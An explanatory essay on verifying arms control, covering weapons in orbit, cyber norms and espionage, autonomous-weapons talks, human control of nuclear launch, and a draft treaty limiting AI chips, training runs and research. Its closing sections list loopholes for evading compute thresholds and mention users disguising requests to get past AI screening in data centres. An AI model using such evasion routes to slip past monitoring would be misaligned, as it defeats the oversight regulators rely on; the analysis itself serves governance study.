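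The talks were meant to keep weapons out of space, but in September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States already had weapons in orbit (Demarest, *There are American weapons in space*, 2026). China and Russia accused Washington of fuelling an arms race and called for space to stay free of weapons (ynet, *US reveals it has deployed weapons in space*, 2026).

A few weeks later, China also tested a weapon in orbit. AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026) carries a Reuters report that a Chinese satellite fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth in late October. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said that China had launched a surface-to-air missile at the same time to hide the test. *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) notes that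 this makes it unclear whether the ground-launched missile was a target or only a cover. It is also not publicly known whether the interception worked. China's foreign ministry did not respond to requests for comment.

Both sides' suspicions now look justified. Bower and Lantis wrote in 2023 that the United States had no public plans for interceptors in orbit, but President Trump's Golden Dome missile defence programme now includes them. China has tested the kind of weapon it spent two decades proposing to ban. The draft treaty would have prohibited both countries' weapons, but the 2022 pledges would not have prohibited either, since China never made one and its weapon did not fly up from Earth to destroy a satellite.

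Meink said that the United States and its allies had long held back on space weapons to discourage others, but that the United States would now have to test them and so had to end its secrecy about what it was doing. Rivals with weapons in orbit have more reason to want rules on close approaches, as their navies did at sea, but neither will easily accept a rule that stops it from testing while the other seems to be ahead.

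### The cyber norms of 2015

States have got further in writing norms for cyberspace, at least on paper. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for peacetime. The General Assembly called on all states to follow them that December. Some of the norms ask for restraint:

- A state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, in breach of international law.
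- It should not attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents, or use its own teams to attack others.
- It should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful acts online.

Other norms ask for cooperation, such as helping a state under attack and reporting flaws in software.

The norm on infrastructure soon failed to prevent an attack. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Russia denied involvement and faced few immediate consequences. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

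The norm also covers damage but not preparation for it. In 2024, American agencies said that Chinese government hackers had spent years inside the networks of American utilities and transport systems to be able to disrupt them in a future conflict. China denied this. If the charge is true, the hackers may have complied with the norm as long as they didn't disrupt anything. Spying requires much the same access as preparing sabotage, so a victim can find an intruder without knowing which of the two the intruder is doing.

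### Commercial espionage

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced a narrower understanding that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". As Xi's state visit approached, the United States had been preparing sanctions over such theft.

The understanding restricted theft according to its purpose. A government could still steal the design of an aircraft engine to learn about a rival's air force, but not to help its own manufacturer. Both thefts would look the same from inside the victim's network, so an investigator would have to find out who received the files. In China, where the state owns the main aircraft companies, the air force and the manufacturer might both get them.

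Known intrusions did fall. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups it linked to China had dropped by about 90% in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding, so the understanding can't have started it. Another company, CrowdStrike, had reported attempted break-ins at seven American technology and drug companies in the first weeks after the announcement.

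Other explanations fit the early timing better. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies, which showed China that investigators could identify individuals. Xi was also tightening control over the army and punishing corruption, so officers took a bigger risk if they stole secrets for private clients. The threat of sanctions in 2015 may then have kept the numbers low.

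The hackers may also have become better at hiding. Suppose they broke into 60 companies a month throughout, but the share of intrusions that investigators found fell from half to 5%. The monthly count would drop from 30 to three, and FireEye would see a 90% fall with no change in the number of intrusions. FireEye did notice that the remaining attacks were more focused and skilful, which suggests that better hiding may explain some of the fall.

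The improvement did not last. By November 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the understanding, and the next month the United States charged two more Chinese hackers. Trade relations had worsened by then, so China may have seen less to gain from restraint. Most plausibly, American pressure reduced one kind of theft for two or three years, and the understanding gave China a dignified way to respond to that pressure. This was a real achievement for an understanding that consisted of a few sentences at a press conference, but it depended on continuing pressure.

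### Who did it?

Enforcing any norm against hacking requires *attribution*, or working out who was responsible. Investigators have to trace an attack to a computer, then to a person, and then to a government that ordered it or at least knew about it. An attacker can make the first step harder by working through hijacked machines in other countries, and a government can make the last step harder by using contractors.

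Attackers can also plant false clues. During the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malicious software disrupted the organisers' computers. Part of the code appeared to match tools used by North Korean hackers, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that someone had forged the match. The American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denied involvement.

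Cyberattacks can sometimes be attributed, and governments now regularly name suspects. But they are often reluctant to reveal their evidence, because it may come from their own spying inside the attacker's network. As with the alleged Chinese nuclear test, other states must then decide whether to trust the accuser. The 2015 norms say that accusations should be substantiated, but they set no standard of proof and name nobody to judge the accusations.

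The norm on territory partly gets around the problem. A victim who can trace an attack only to a server in another country can ask that country's government to shut the server down. If the government refuses, it can no longer say that it didn't know about the attack, whoever the attackers were. But a government that wants to protect the attackers can promise to investigate and then delay.

The UN talks have continued despite these disputes. In 2018 they split into a group favoured by the United States and another proposed by Russia, but both endorsed the 2015 norms in 2021. A further group, open to all states, adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. The report set up a permanent body, due to start work in 2026, to replace these temporary groups. Plans for it include yearly plenary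 meetings, two specialised groups and a review conference every five years.

The permanent body keeps the subject on the agenda, but it decides by consensus and has no power to investigate an attack or assign blame. As in outer space, Russia wants it to lead to a binding treaty, while Western states mostly want governments to follow the norms they have already accepted.

### The case for behavioural arms control

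In *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, Kühn and Williams (2024) want to make this kind of rule the main tool of arms control between the United States and China. They consider traditional nuclear arms control dead because China won't accept limits on its arsenal that lock in an American or Russian lead, and the US Senate is too divided to approve treaties. They instead propose informal initiatives, based on three principles, to restrain the actions most likely to cause escalation.

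*Informality* means using joint or unilateral declarations instead of treaties. These declarations are modelled on the promises Washington and Moscow made in 1991 and 1992 to cut their short-range nuclear weapons. *Responsibility* means avoiding acts that states generally regard as destabilising. This resembles Cold War confidence-building, but with more emphasis on a state's reputation. *Multidimensionality* means covering non-nuclear technologies and including states besides the great powers.

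Their proposals for the United States and China are more specific than these principles. Each country could promise not to launch cyberattacks on the other's nuclear command systems or attack early-warning satellites early in a crisis. They could notify each other of missile launches, as China and Russia already do. They could also stop testing missiles that release a weapon from low orbit, which can approach from an unexpected direction. China tested one in 2021. None of this would require China to reveal how many warheads it has. China might also gain prestige, since arms control between Washington and Moscow used to mark both as responsible great powers.

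The 1991 promises are an odd model for limits on conduct, because they limited weapons. They show that states can make informal cuts quickly, but not whether rules of behaviour work. Kühn and Williams pair informal commitments with limits on conduct mainly because both suit current politics.

Norms of responsible behaviour require someone to decide which behaviour is responsible, and the decision will favour somebody's interests. The United States and its allies have led most of the recent initiatives, including those on outer space and an American declaration on military AI. Informal rules also tend to favour powerful states, which face fewer constraints on how they use their power. China disagrees with the United States about which behaviour is irresponsible. When American officials propose rules for safe encounters at sea, China replies that preventing crises should come before managing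 them, by which it means that American warships should stay away.

Kühn and Williams offer two answers. The first is a moral argument that other states might come to see American proposals as sincere, because Russia made nuclear threats over Ukraine while the United States showed restraint. This argument is weaker now because, since they wrote, the United States has announced a return to nuclear testing and disclosed weapons in orbit. The second answer is that the United States needs the support of countries such as India, Brazil and South Africa, which can demand changes to the rules in return. This is more convincing because it doesn't require anyone to trust American motives, but it works only while an American government wants that support. Kühn and Williams listed Donald Trump's re-election among the reasons for doubt.

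They also concede that China may not be interested, that American allies may fear a deal made without them, and that poorer countries may resent having to take sides. Another objection is that informal promises are easy to drop. The Soviet moratorium on anti-satellite weapons and the understanding on commercial espionage each coincided with a few years of restraint, but neither had a procedure for handling the suspicions that followed. The navies' annual reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement suggest that such a procedure matters at least as much as the promise.

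Who defines responsible conduct also matters less when a rule names a particular act. Brazil can see that a missile has destroyed a satellite without accepting an American view of responsibility. It would find it much harder to judge whether one satellite had approached another "responsibly", or whether hackers inside a power company were only spying.

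## Rules on the military use of AI

Suppose an army has 10,000 small attack drones, each steered by a pilot who watches video from its camera. The army then installs a program that recognises tanks and steers the drones into them without a pilot. The drones look the same as before, and the army could delete the program before an inspector arrived.

A ceiling on autonomous weapons would be much harder to check than a ceiling on missile silos. No part of a drone reliably indicates autonomy. Even a remotely piloted drone needs a processor to stay level and send video, and the same chip can often run a recognition program.

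An autonomous weapon need not be a single object. UN talks on these weapons take place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE on LAWS). The group's draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. The combination must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". For example, one drone could carry the explosive and another the camera, while the program runs on a computer in a truck.

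Autonomous weapons are also older than modern AI. Guns such as the American Phalanx, which have protected warships since about 1980, can fire at incoming missiles automatically, faster than a sailor could react. A ban on all autonomous weapons would cover these guns, and few navies would give them up.

Many states review whether a new weapon is lawful before they field it, but a later software update can change what the weapon attacks. In September 2026, France and the United States both listed the review of modified weapons among the questions the experts had not settled, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

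### Three rules for one drone

States could ban a class of autonomous weapons, require human control over each attack, or limit what a drone may attack, where and for how long.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that states may not develop or use autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The phrase closely follows the definition in the 1997 landmine convention. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a serious risk of unlawfully killing people, such as wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects police forces and armed groups to acquire them. The ICRC repeated its call for a ban in December in *Machines should not make life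 and death decisions* (2026).

Under this rule, a drone that recognises only tanks is lawful, but it becomes unlawful if someone loads a file that lets it recognise people. An engineer can take a landmine apart and see that a footstep sets it off, but to learn what triggers the drone, the engineer would have to capture one with its memory intact, and would still not know what was loaded on the others. The proposal is also less of a ban on the weapon itself than it sounds, because it prohibits development and use. An army that only stored such drones would not clearly be in breach.

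A ban also has to specify which weapons count as autonomous. Before the experts adopted their final definition on 4 September 2026, their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that it depends on what a system "is capable of". According to the United Nations transcript, the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. Under the capability definition, inspectors do not have to judge intent, which the biological and chemical conventions require. However, the definition also covers a drone that usually has a pilot but could attack without one.

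The definition makes an exception if the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific targets and the timing. The exception covers an officer who sends the drones against six particular tanks beside a bridge. It does not apply if the order is to attack any tank in the valley, because the drones then choose the targets. An order that outsiders never see can therefore determine whether the rules cover a flight.

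Under a requirement of human control, attacking without enough human judgement would be a breach. The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate" judgement and control, but did not say how much would be enough. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones and each proposes a target every five minutes. The operator has to decide on 240 proposed attacks an hour, or one every 15 seconds. An operator who trusts the machine too readily, a tendency specialists call *automation bias*, might approve them all, and the log would still contain a human approval for every attack.

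The attacked side would have little evidence of what the operator did. If a drone hits its target despite radio jamming, it may have chosen the target without an operator. But a pilot may have locked it onto the target a few seconds before jamming cut the radio link, or steered it through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. If 90% of uncontrolled attacks and 60% of controlled ones would succeed despite jamming, O'Neill's ratio for this evidence is only 1.5. The attacker's own logs would be better evidence. An army could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log with a neutral party to show that it had not rewritten the log later, though this would not prove that the original entries were accurate.

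Limits on target, place and duration regulate the results of an attack more directly. The December draft suggested restricting the types of target, the time, the area and the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own. If the drone's program mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 5% on a short flight past 50 civilian vehicles (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) and about 86% on a long flight past 2,000.

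Breaches of these limits leave better evidence, such as a crater, the time of the strike and the wreck of whatever the drone hit. The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Such weapons could not attack a bus that carried soldiers in the morning and might carry civilians again by the afternoon. If a drone did hit the bus, an accuser would still have to show that it was acting autonomously, because a piloted drone might lawfully attack the same bus. Outsiders also cannot know when a drone has left its permitted area if a commander sets that area in secret orders.

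| Rule | What counts as a breach | Best evidence | What would remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban on autonomous weapons that target people** | Developing or using one | Software from a captured drone, test records | What other drones contain |
| **Human control over each attack** | Attacking without enough human judgement | Control-room logs, operators' testimony | How carefully the operator thought |
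| **Limits on target, place and duration** | Attacking the wrong kind of target, or outside the permitted area or time | Wreckage, location and time of the strike | Whether a pilot was in control, and what the orders permitted |

The third rule is the easiest to check, and would be easier still if states published the limits and applied them to piloted drones too. But states would then give up much more than autonomy, so they would probably agree to this only for places such as cities or the areas around nuclear plants.

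### The talks in Geneva

The experts' group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that regulates individual weapons through separate protocols. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently. The experts chose a broader test for autonomous weapons, based on what a weapon is capable of doing. Protocols bind only the states that accept them, and 111 had accepted the laser protocol by May 2026.

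On 4 September 2026, the experts agreed by consensus on elements for a future document on autonomous weapons. The elements call for a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on targets, time and area, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible. They also state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

The draft lost some of its stronger provisions. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but the ICRC's August paper confirms that the draft had contained the last four. The cuts matter for verification because reviewers could have examined a weapon's design and reliability before anyone used it. With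 fewer such requirements, more of the text depends on what happens in battle.

The treaty's review conference in November then had to decide whether to begin negotiations. The fullest account is *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year, with 25 days of meetings in 2027. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could update such a document more easily and apply it without waiting for ratification.

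The conference chose neither and instead told the experts to meet ten days a year, write a document by 2028, and recommend whether it should be binding. This goes further than the previous mandate, which covered only elements of a document, but the decision does not contain the word "negotiate". ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

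Governments fall into roughly three groups. One group wants a binding treaty and argues that the laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces this group's growth from 42 states in September 2025. By November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. This looser test makes the growth look larger.

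The opponents include the United States, Russia and Turkey. Russia says existing law is sufficient, autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and each state should choose its own form of human control. Turkey accepted the September text only on the understanding that control need not be constant or direct, and that nothing in the text requires states to share source code. If that reading prevails, outsiders will have no right to see the source code, which is the best evidence of what a drone can do.

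A middle group puts more weight on keeping the major powers involved. India wants more time for discussion and warns against stigmatising new technology. Japan wants rules that can gain consensus. France was willing to negotiate but also to accept a weaker mandate, and China called for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

A committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution, voted 163 to 5 on 29 October, with 9 abstentions, to urge the treaty's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Supporters could take the text out of Geneva, as supporters of the test ban did in 1996. South Africa and India oppose this because it could split the rules among several forums, and a treaty without the main drone powers would leave their drones unrestricted. If supporters stay in Geneva,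 any one state can block the experts from recommending a binding protocol in 2028.

### The 2023 declaration

The United States presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. The declaration covers all military AI, including logistics and intelligence software, but is not legally binding.

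Endorsing states pledge to review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, define what each system is for, test it throughout its life, and train its users to guard against automation bias. They also pledge to maintain the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Most of these are management duties that a government can fulfil without giving up any weapon.

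Such duties have some value, since an army that tests its drones properly will probably hit fewer civilians, and allies can compare their methods without revealing much to an enemy. But the declaration sets no standard that tests must meet and provides for no inspections, so a poor test could satisfy it. The February draft included human control over nuclear decisions, but the November version left it out.

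Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. That number overstates its later standing, because the declaration has no permanent organisation and relied heavily on American leadership. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, part of a separate series on military AI, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a similar document. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and the United States and China did not. The American vote at the UN in October 2026 shows the same change, since the United States had voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023.

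### Human control of nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment consists of a sentence in each government's account of the meeting, not a signed agreement.

The Lima sentence does not define "decision", which could mean only the final order. In that case, a computer could detect an attack, judge whether it was real, and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States had promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which would include early warning and the transmission of orders.

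The earlier stages matter because leaders depend on them. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Suppose an AI warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. A president who read "99% accurate" on a screen could easily conclude that the attack was almost certainly real, while still having full control of the decision.

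The statement also leaves open how far in advance a human may decide. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send launch orders if a nuclear attack cut off its leaders. A few officers in a bunker reportedly had to take the last step. If a leader switched on a version without those officers, a human would have made the decision, but perhaps days before the launch and without knowing the circumstances.

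Nuclear forces already use AI in some of the work around these decisions. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large streams of data. Kimball warns that greater speed could weaken human oversight of the decisions and the plans behind them.

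AI's speed could also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need 10 to assess the warning, and forces need another 10 to carry out an order. The president then has 10 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to four minutes, the president could have 16. But the president gains nothing if planners use the six minutes saved to require an earlier launch. A useful rule would therefore protect the time people have to decide as well as their authority to do so.

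### From principle to procedure

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. These could resemble existing launch practice. American crews must authenticate an order, and two officers must act together to launch a land-based missile. The United States also seeks to confirm an attack with two different kinds of sensor: satellites that detect a missile's heat and radars that track its flight.

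Governments could promise to keep such steps and not to give any computer the means to complete them. They could also agree never to count an AI system's assessment as one of the two confirmations, since it may rely on the same faulty data as the sensor it is supposed to check.

A state could demonstrate some of this on a training console. Visitors could watch a crew receive a simulated order, confirm that nothing happens until two people act, and see the crew reject a false alarm. As in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the host would choose the time and place, which would limit what the visitors learned.

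The demonstration would prove that humans can control a launch, but it would not rule out a second, automatic channel like the one feared in Perimeter. To rule that out, inspectors would have to trace the whole command network, which is among a nuclear power's most important secrets because the same knowledge would help an enemy disable it. A realistic agreement would probably be limited to written procedures, demonstrations and regular meetings where each side could ask about the other's changes.

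### Is an unverifiable pledge empty?

A sceptic would say that a state can make such a pledge, break it in secret and still be trusted to keep it. Rivals who believed the pledge would be worse off than if they had remained suspicious.

Self-interest makes leaders likely to keep the nuclear pledge, because few would want a computer to start a nuclear war on their behalf. But this also suggests that the pledge changes little. The pledge is weakest for a government that fears a first strike could kill its leaders before they respond, since an automatic system might then seem the only reliable deterrent. For drones, self-interest often works against human control. An army that loses drones to jamming every day has a strong reason to let them finish attacks without an operator. By Scharre and Lamberth's criteria, restraint would be less desirable for drones than for nuclear launch.

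The reply from military procedure is more persuasive. Once a pledge is written into orders, checklists and training, a government can break it only by changing what many people do. If 200 people know about a breach and each has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 63% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). This protection is much weaker for drones, because if five programmers can install the unlawful software, the chance falls to about 2.5%. Governments can also rewrite their procedures openly, so this reply holds only while they want to keep them.

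A third defence is that weak promises can become stronger rules. Gas is the best example, but states banned its possession only 68 years after banning its use. Support for the voluntary rules on military AI has also shrunk recently among the states that matter most. The Lima statement made progress by bringing China into a commitment that three Western powers had already made, but neither party to the statement agreed to a procedure for raising doubts about the other's compliance.

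## Limits on developing AI: chips, training runs and research

Rules on military use apply to AI systems that already exist. Governments could also limit the development of new ones. Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, which gradually adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. A treaty could therefore limit chips, training runs or research. Chips are objects, and inspectors can count them. A training run, the computation that produces a model, is an activity, but a large one occupies a building full of chips and uses a great deal of electricity. Research into better training methods is also an activity, but a few people can do much of it on a few machines.

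Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limits on chips, training runs and research in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build *superintelligence*, AI much more capable than humans. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist yet. But the draft contains exact numbers, so readers can work out how the three kinds of limit depend on one another.

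### Counting chips

The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that performs up to 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft takes as standard. A set of up to 16 H100s needs no supervision (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). Larger clusters must be in facilities that the state has declared and that inspectors can monitor. Each state has 120 days to register these clusters. It must then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

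This limit applies to the chips themselves. Keeping seventeen H100s at an undeclared site is a breach even if they are used to forecast the weather or not used at all.

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them. China is building its own supply chain, but it too consists of a few large factories.

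Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The limit of 16 is therefore far below what agencies can detect using satellites and electricity records. For small clusters, the coalition would rely on sales records, informers and each government's own police, with foreign inspectors watching, so governments would run much of the search even if they wanted to hide chips.

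### Three bands for training runs

The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a run. It treats new models differently from further training of a finished model, which it calls post-training.

| Size of the run | Training a new model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| **Up to 10²² FLOP** | No oversight | No oversight |
| **10²² to 10²³** | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
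| **10²³ to 10²⁴** | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| **Above 10²⁴** | Banned | Banned |

A hypothetical training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP that produces a new model would use half the permitted maximum and 50 times the amount that triggers monitoring. The developer would have to report the run in advance, let the coalition's staff review the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The run could use only training methods on an approved list.

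If the developer spent the same computation on improving a model that existed before the treaty, the run would be illegal, because the draft counts all such training as post-training. The rule is stricter for these models because by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published many of them for anyone to download. A treaty can't recall those models, but it can restrict large improvements to them. An inspector could not tell the lawful run from the unlawful one by watching the chips alone, and would have to know which model the developer started with.

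Starting either run without approval would be a breach. The draft presumes that unauthorised training beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. For the same reason, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan prohibited the operation itself, whatever the motive.

The chip limit supports the training limit by making secret runs slow. With settings that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, a year to complete the hypothetical run, and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. But a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, which intelligence agencies might not find, would reach 10²⁴ in about 12 days. Inspectors who came once a month could miss such a run entirely and still find the chips, so verifying the training limit depends mostly on controlling chips.

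### What a tenfold gain in efficiency does

A model's abilities depend on the training method as well as the amount of computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, the computation needed falls tenfold in about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3).

After a tenfold gain in training efficiency, the hypothetical run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would produce a model that used to need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the ban's threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek used slightly less, roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for its R1 model. The run would still be in the middle band, so the inspectors could lawfully approve it. At the lower threshold, anyone with 16 H100s could train a model in a week, with no oversight, that used to need 10²³ FLOP and official approval.

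To keep the same models out of reach, the coalition would have to lower the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ and the monitoring threshold from 10²² to 10²¹. It would also have to lower the chip limit, since 16 H100s would reach the new ban threshold in 73 days, compared with two years for the old one. Restoring the two-year delay would require a limit of 1.6 H100s. After a second tenfold gain, the limit would have to be 0.16 H100s, roughly the capacity of one home computer. The coalition would then have to regulate ordinary consumers or give up on keeping those models out of reach.

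Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, on its own cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

A computing threshold stands in for a danger that nobody can measure in advance, and it is a flawed proxy because its relation to that danger shifts as technology changes. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests did not have this problem, because a 150-kiloton explosion is equally powerful however much technology advances.

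*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests recalibrating thresholds by testing models on a broad set of tasks. When a model matched earlier performance with less computation, regulators would lower the limit. This is sensible, but it works only after someone has built the more efficient model and let regulators test it. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China accept it. Either country would have a reason to refuse if its own researchers had found the more efficient method.

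Developers can also evade a threshold with methods they already have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists four loopholes from earlier work. A developer can improve an existing model with a training run too small to count, train a small model to copy a large one, enlarge a model after its first training, or let a finished model compute for longer on each question. The draft's separate limit on post-training narrows the first loophole but does little about the last, which involves no training.

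### Research that fits in a small room

Because efficiency gains would undermine the other limits, the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across scattered clusters, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. An international office would classify this work as *controlled* or *prohibited*. States would have to monitor controlled research and make it available for review, and stop prohibited research, including funding, teaching and publishing it. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

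The boundary between permitted and prohibited research depends on what a discovery would make possible, which researchers often can't predict. A hospital team might find a method for training its scan-reading program with a tenth of the computation. The work is permitted if the method helps only with scans, but not if it also works for language models, and the team may not know which is true.

Research also needs little equipment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much computing each took. About half needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, half the number the draft would leave unsupervised. The experiments that produced the transformer used one machine with eight older chips, together less than a tenth as fast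 as a single H100, and took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, or 1/250 of the draft's monitoring threshold.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, which papers seldom report, and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They probably understate how much computing the researchers used. But researchers short of chips would economise, so the figures don't show the minimum they would need. The amount of hardware used to develop new innovations has roughly doubled each year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, and a tight limit on chips would slow research more than it would now.

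*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that many ideas work in small tests but fail in large models. A secret laboratory could make a discovery with eight chips but might need thousands to confirm that it works in a large model. Monitoring chips could therefore reinforce the research ban, much as the scarcity of uranium reinforced Section T of the Iran deal.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

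Scher's study lists 28 mechanisms for verifying a ban on AI research, without taking a position on which research states should ban.

| Purpose | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding covert projects** | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| **Monitoring declared organisations** | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
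| **Checking how declared chips are used** | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, screening of what users ask models to do |
| **Non-proliferation** | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research, and secret methods, from spreading |

The total overstates what inspectors could do. Five of the 28, including all three in the last group, are not verification in the usual sense, and others are weak. Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening staff. Signed statements of compliance from employees would do little against a capable cheat.

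Scher expects whistleblowers and spies to provide the best evidence of covert projects, as they did in the nuclear and biological cases. For declared companies, Scher prefers software that reads code and reports only violations, because human inspectors would see trade secrets. Reviewing large training runs for unfamiliar methods also looks promising. A secret team could still make a discovery, but could not use it in a monitored data centre without revealing it to inspectors. The review would not stop a state that also had a large secret data centre.

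A research ban could be useful even if some people evaded it. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and lost funding would reduce the effort going into such research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, efficiency would improve by about 12% a year instead of threefold, and a tenfold gain would take 21 years instead of two. Assuming a proportional slowdown is optimistic, because the people who carried on might be unusually talented, and one more discovery like the transformer would bring most of those 21 years of progress at once.

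### When AI does the research

The ban is easier to check while progress depends on human researchers. Scher puts the number who matter at thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could learn many of their names, interview them and notice if several moved to the same military institute.

AI systems that do research remove this constraint. A project that used ten engineers and thousands of copies of a model instead of 200 scientists would have ten possible informers rather than 200. The copies need only chips and electricity. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification, and expects them to become more dangerous once human experts are no longer necessary.

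Automation also helps inspectors. An AI system's work passes through computers that can record all of it, and inspectors could read its notes with few of the objections that reading a scientist's would raise. In declared data centres, software could screen every request for signs of prohibited research, or allow only approved models to run. Users might evade the screening by disguising their requests, and the AI reviewing them might be unreliable.

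Automation therefore makes research easier to monitor in declared data centres but harder to find elsewhere. A state that intends to cheat can choose where to do the work, so automation probably makes cheating easier overall.

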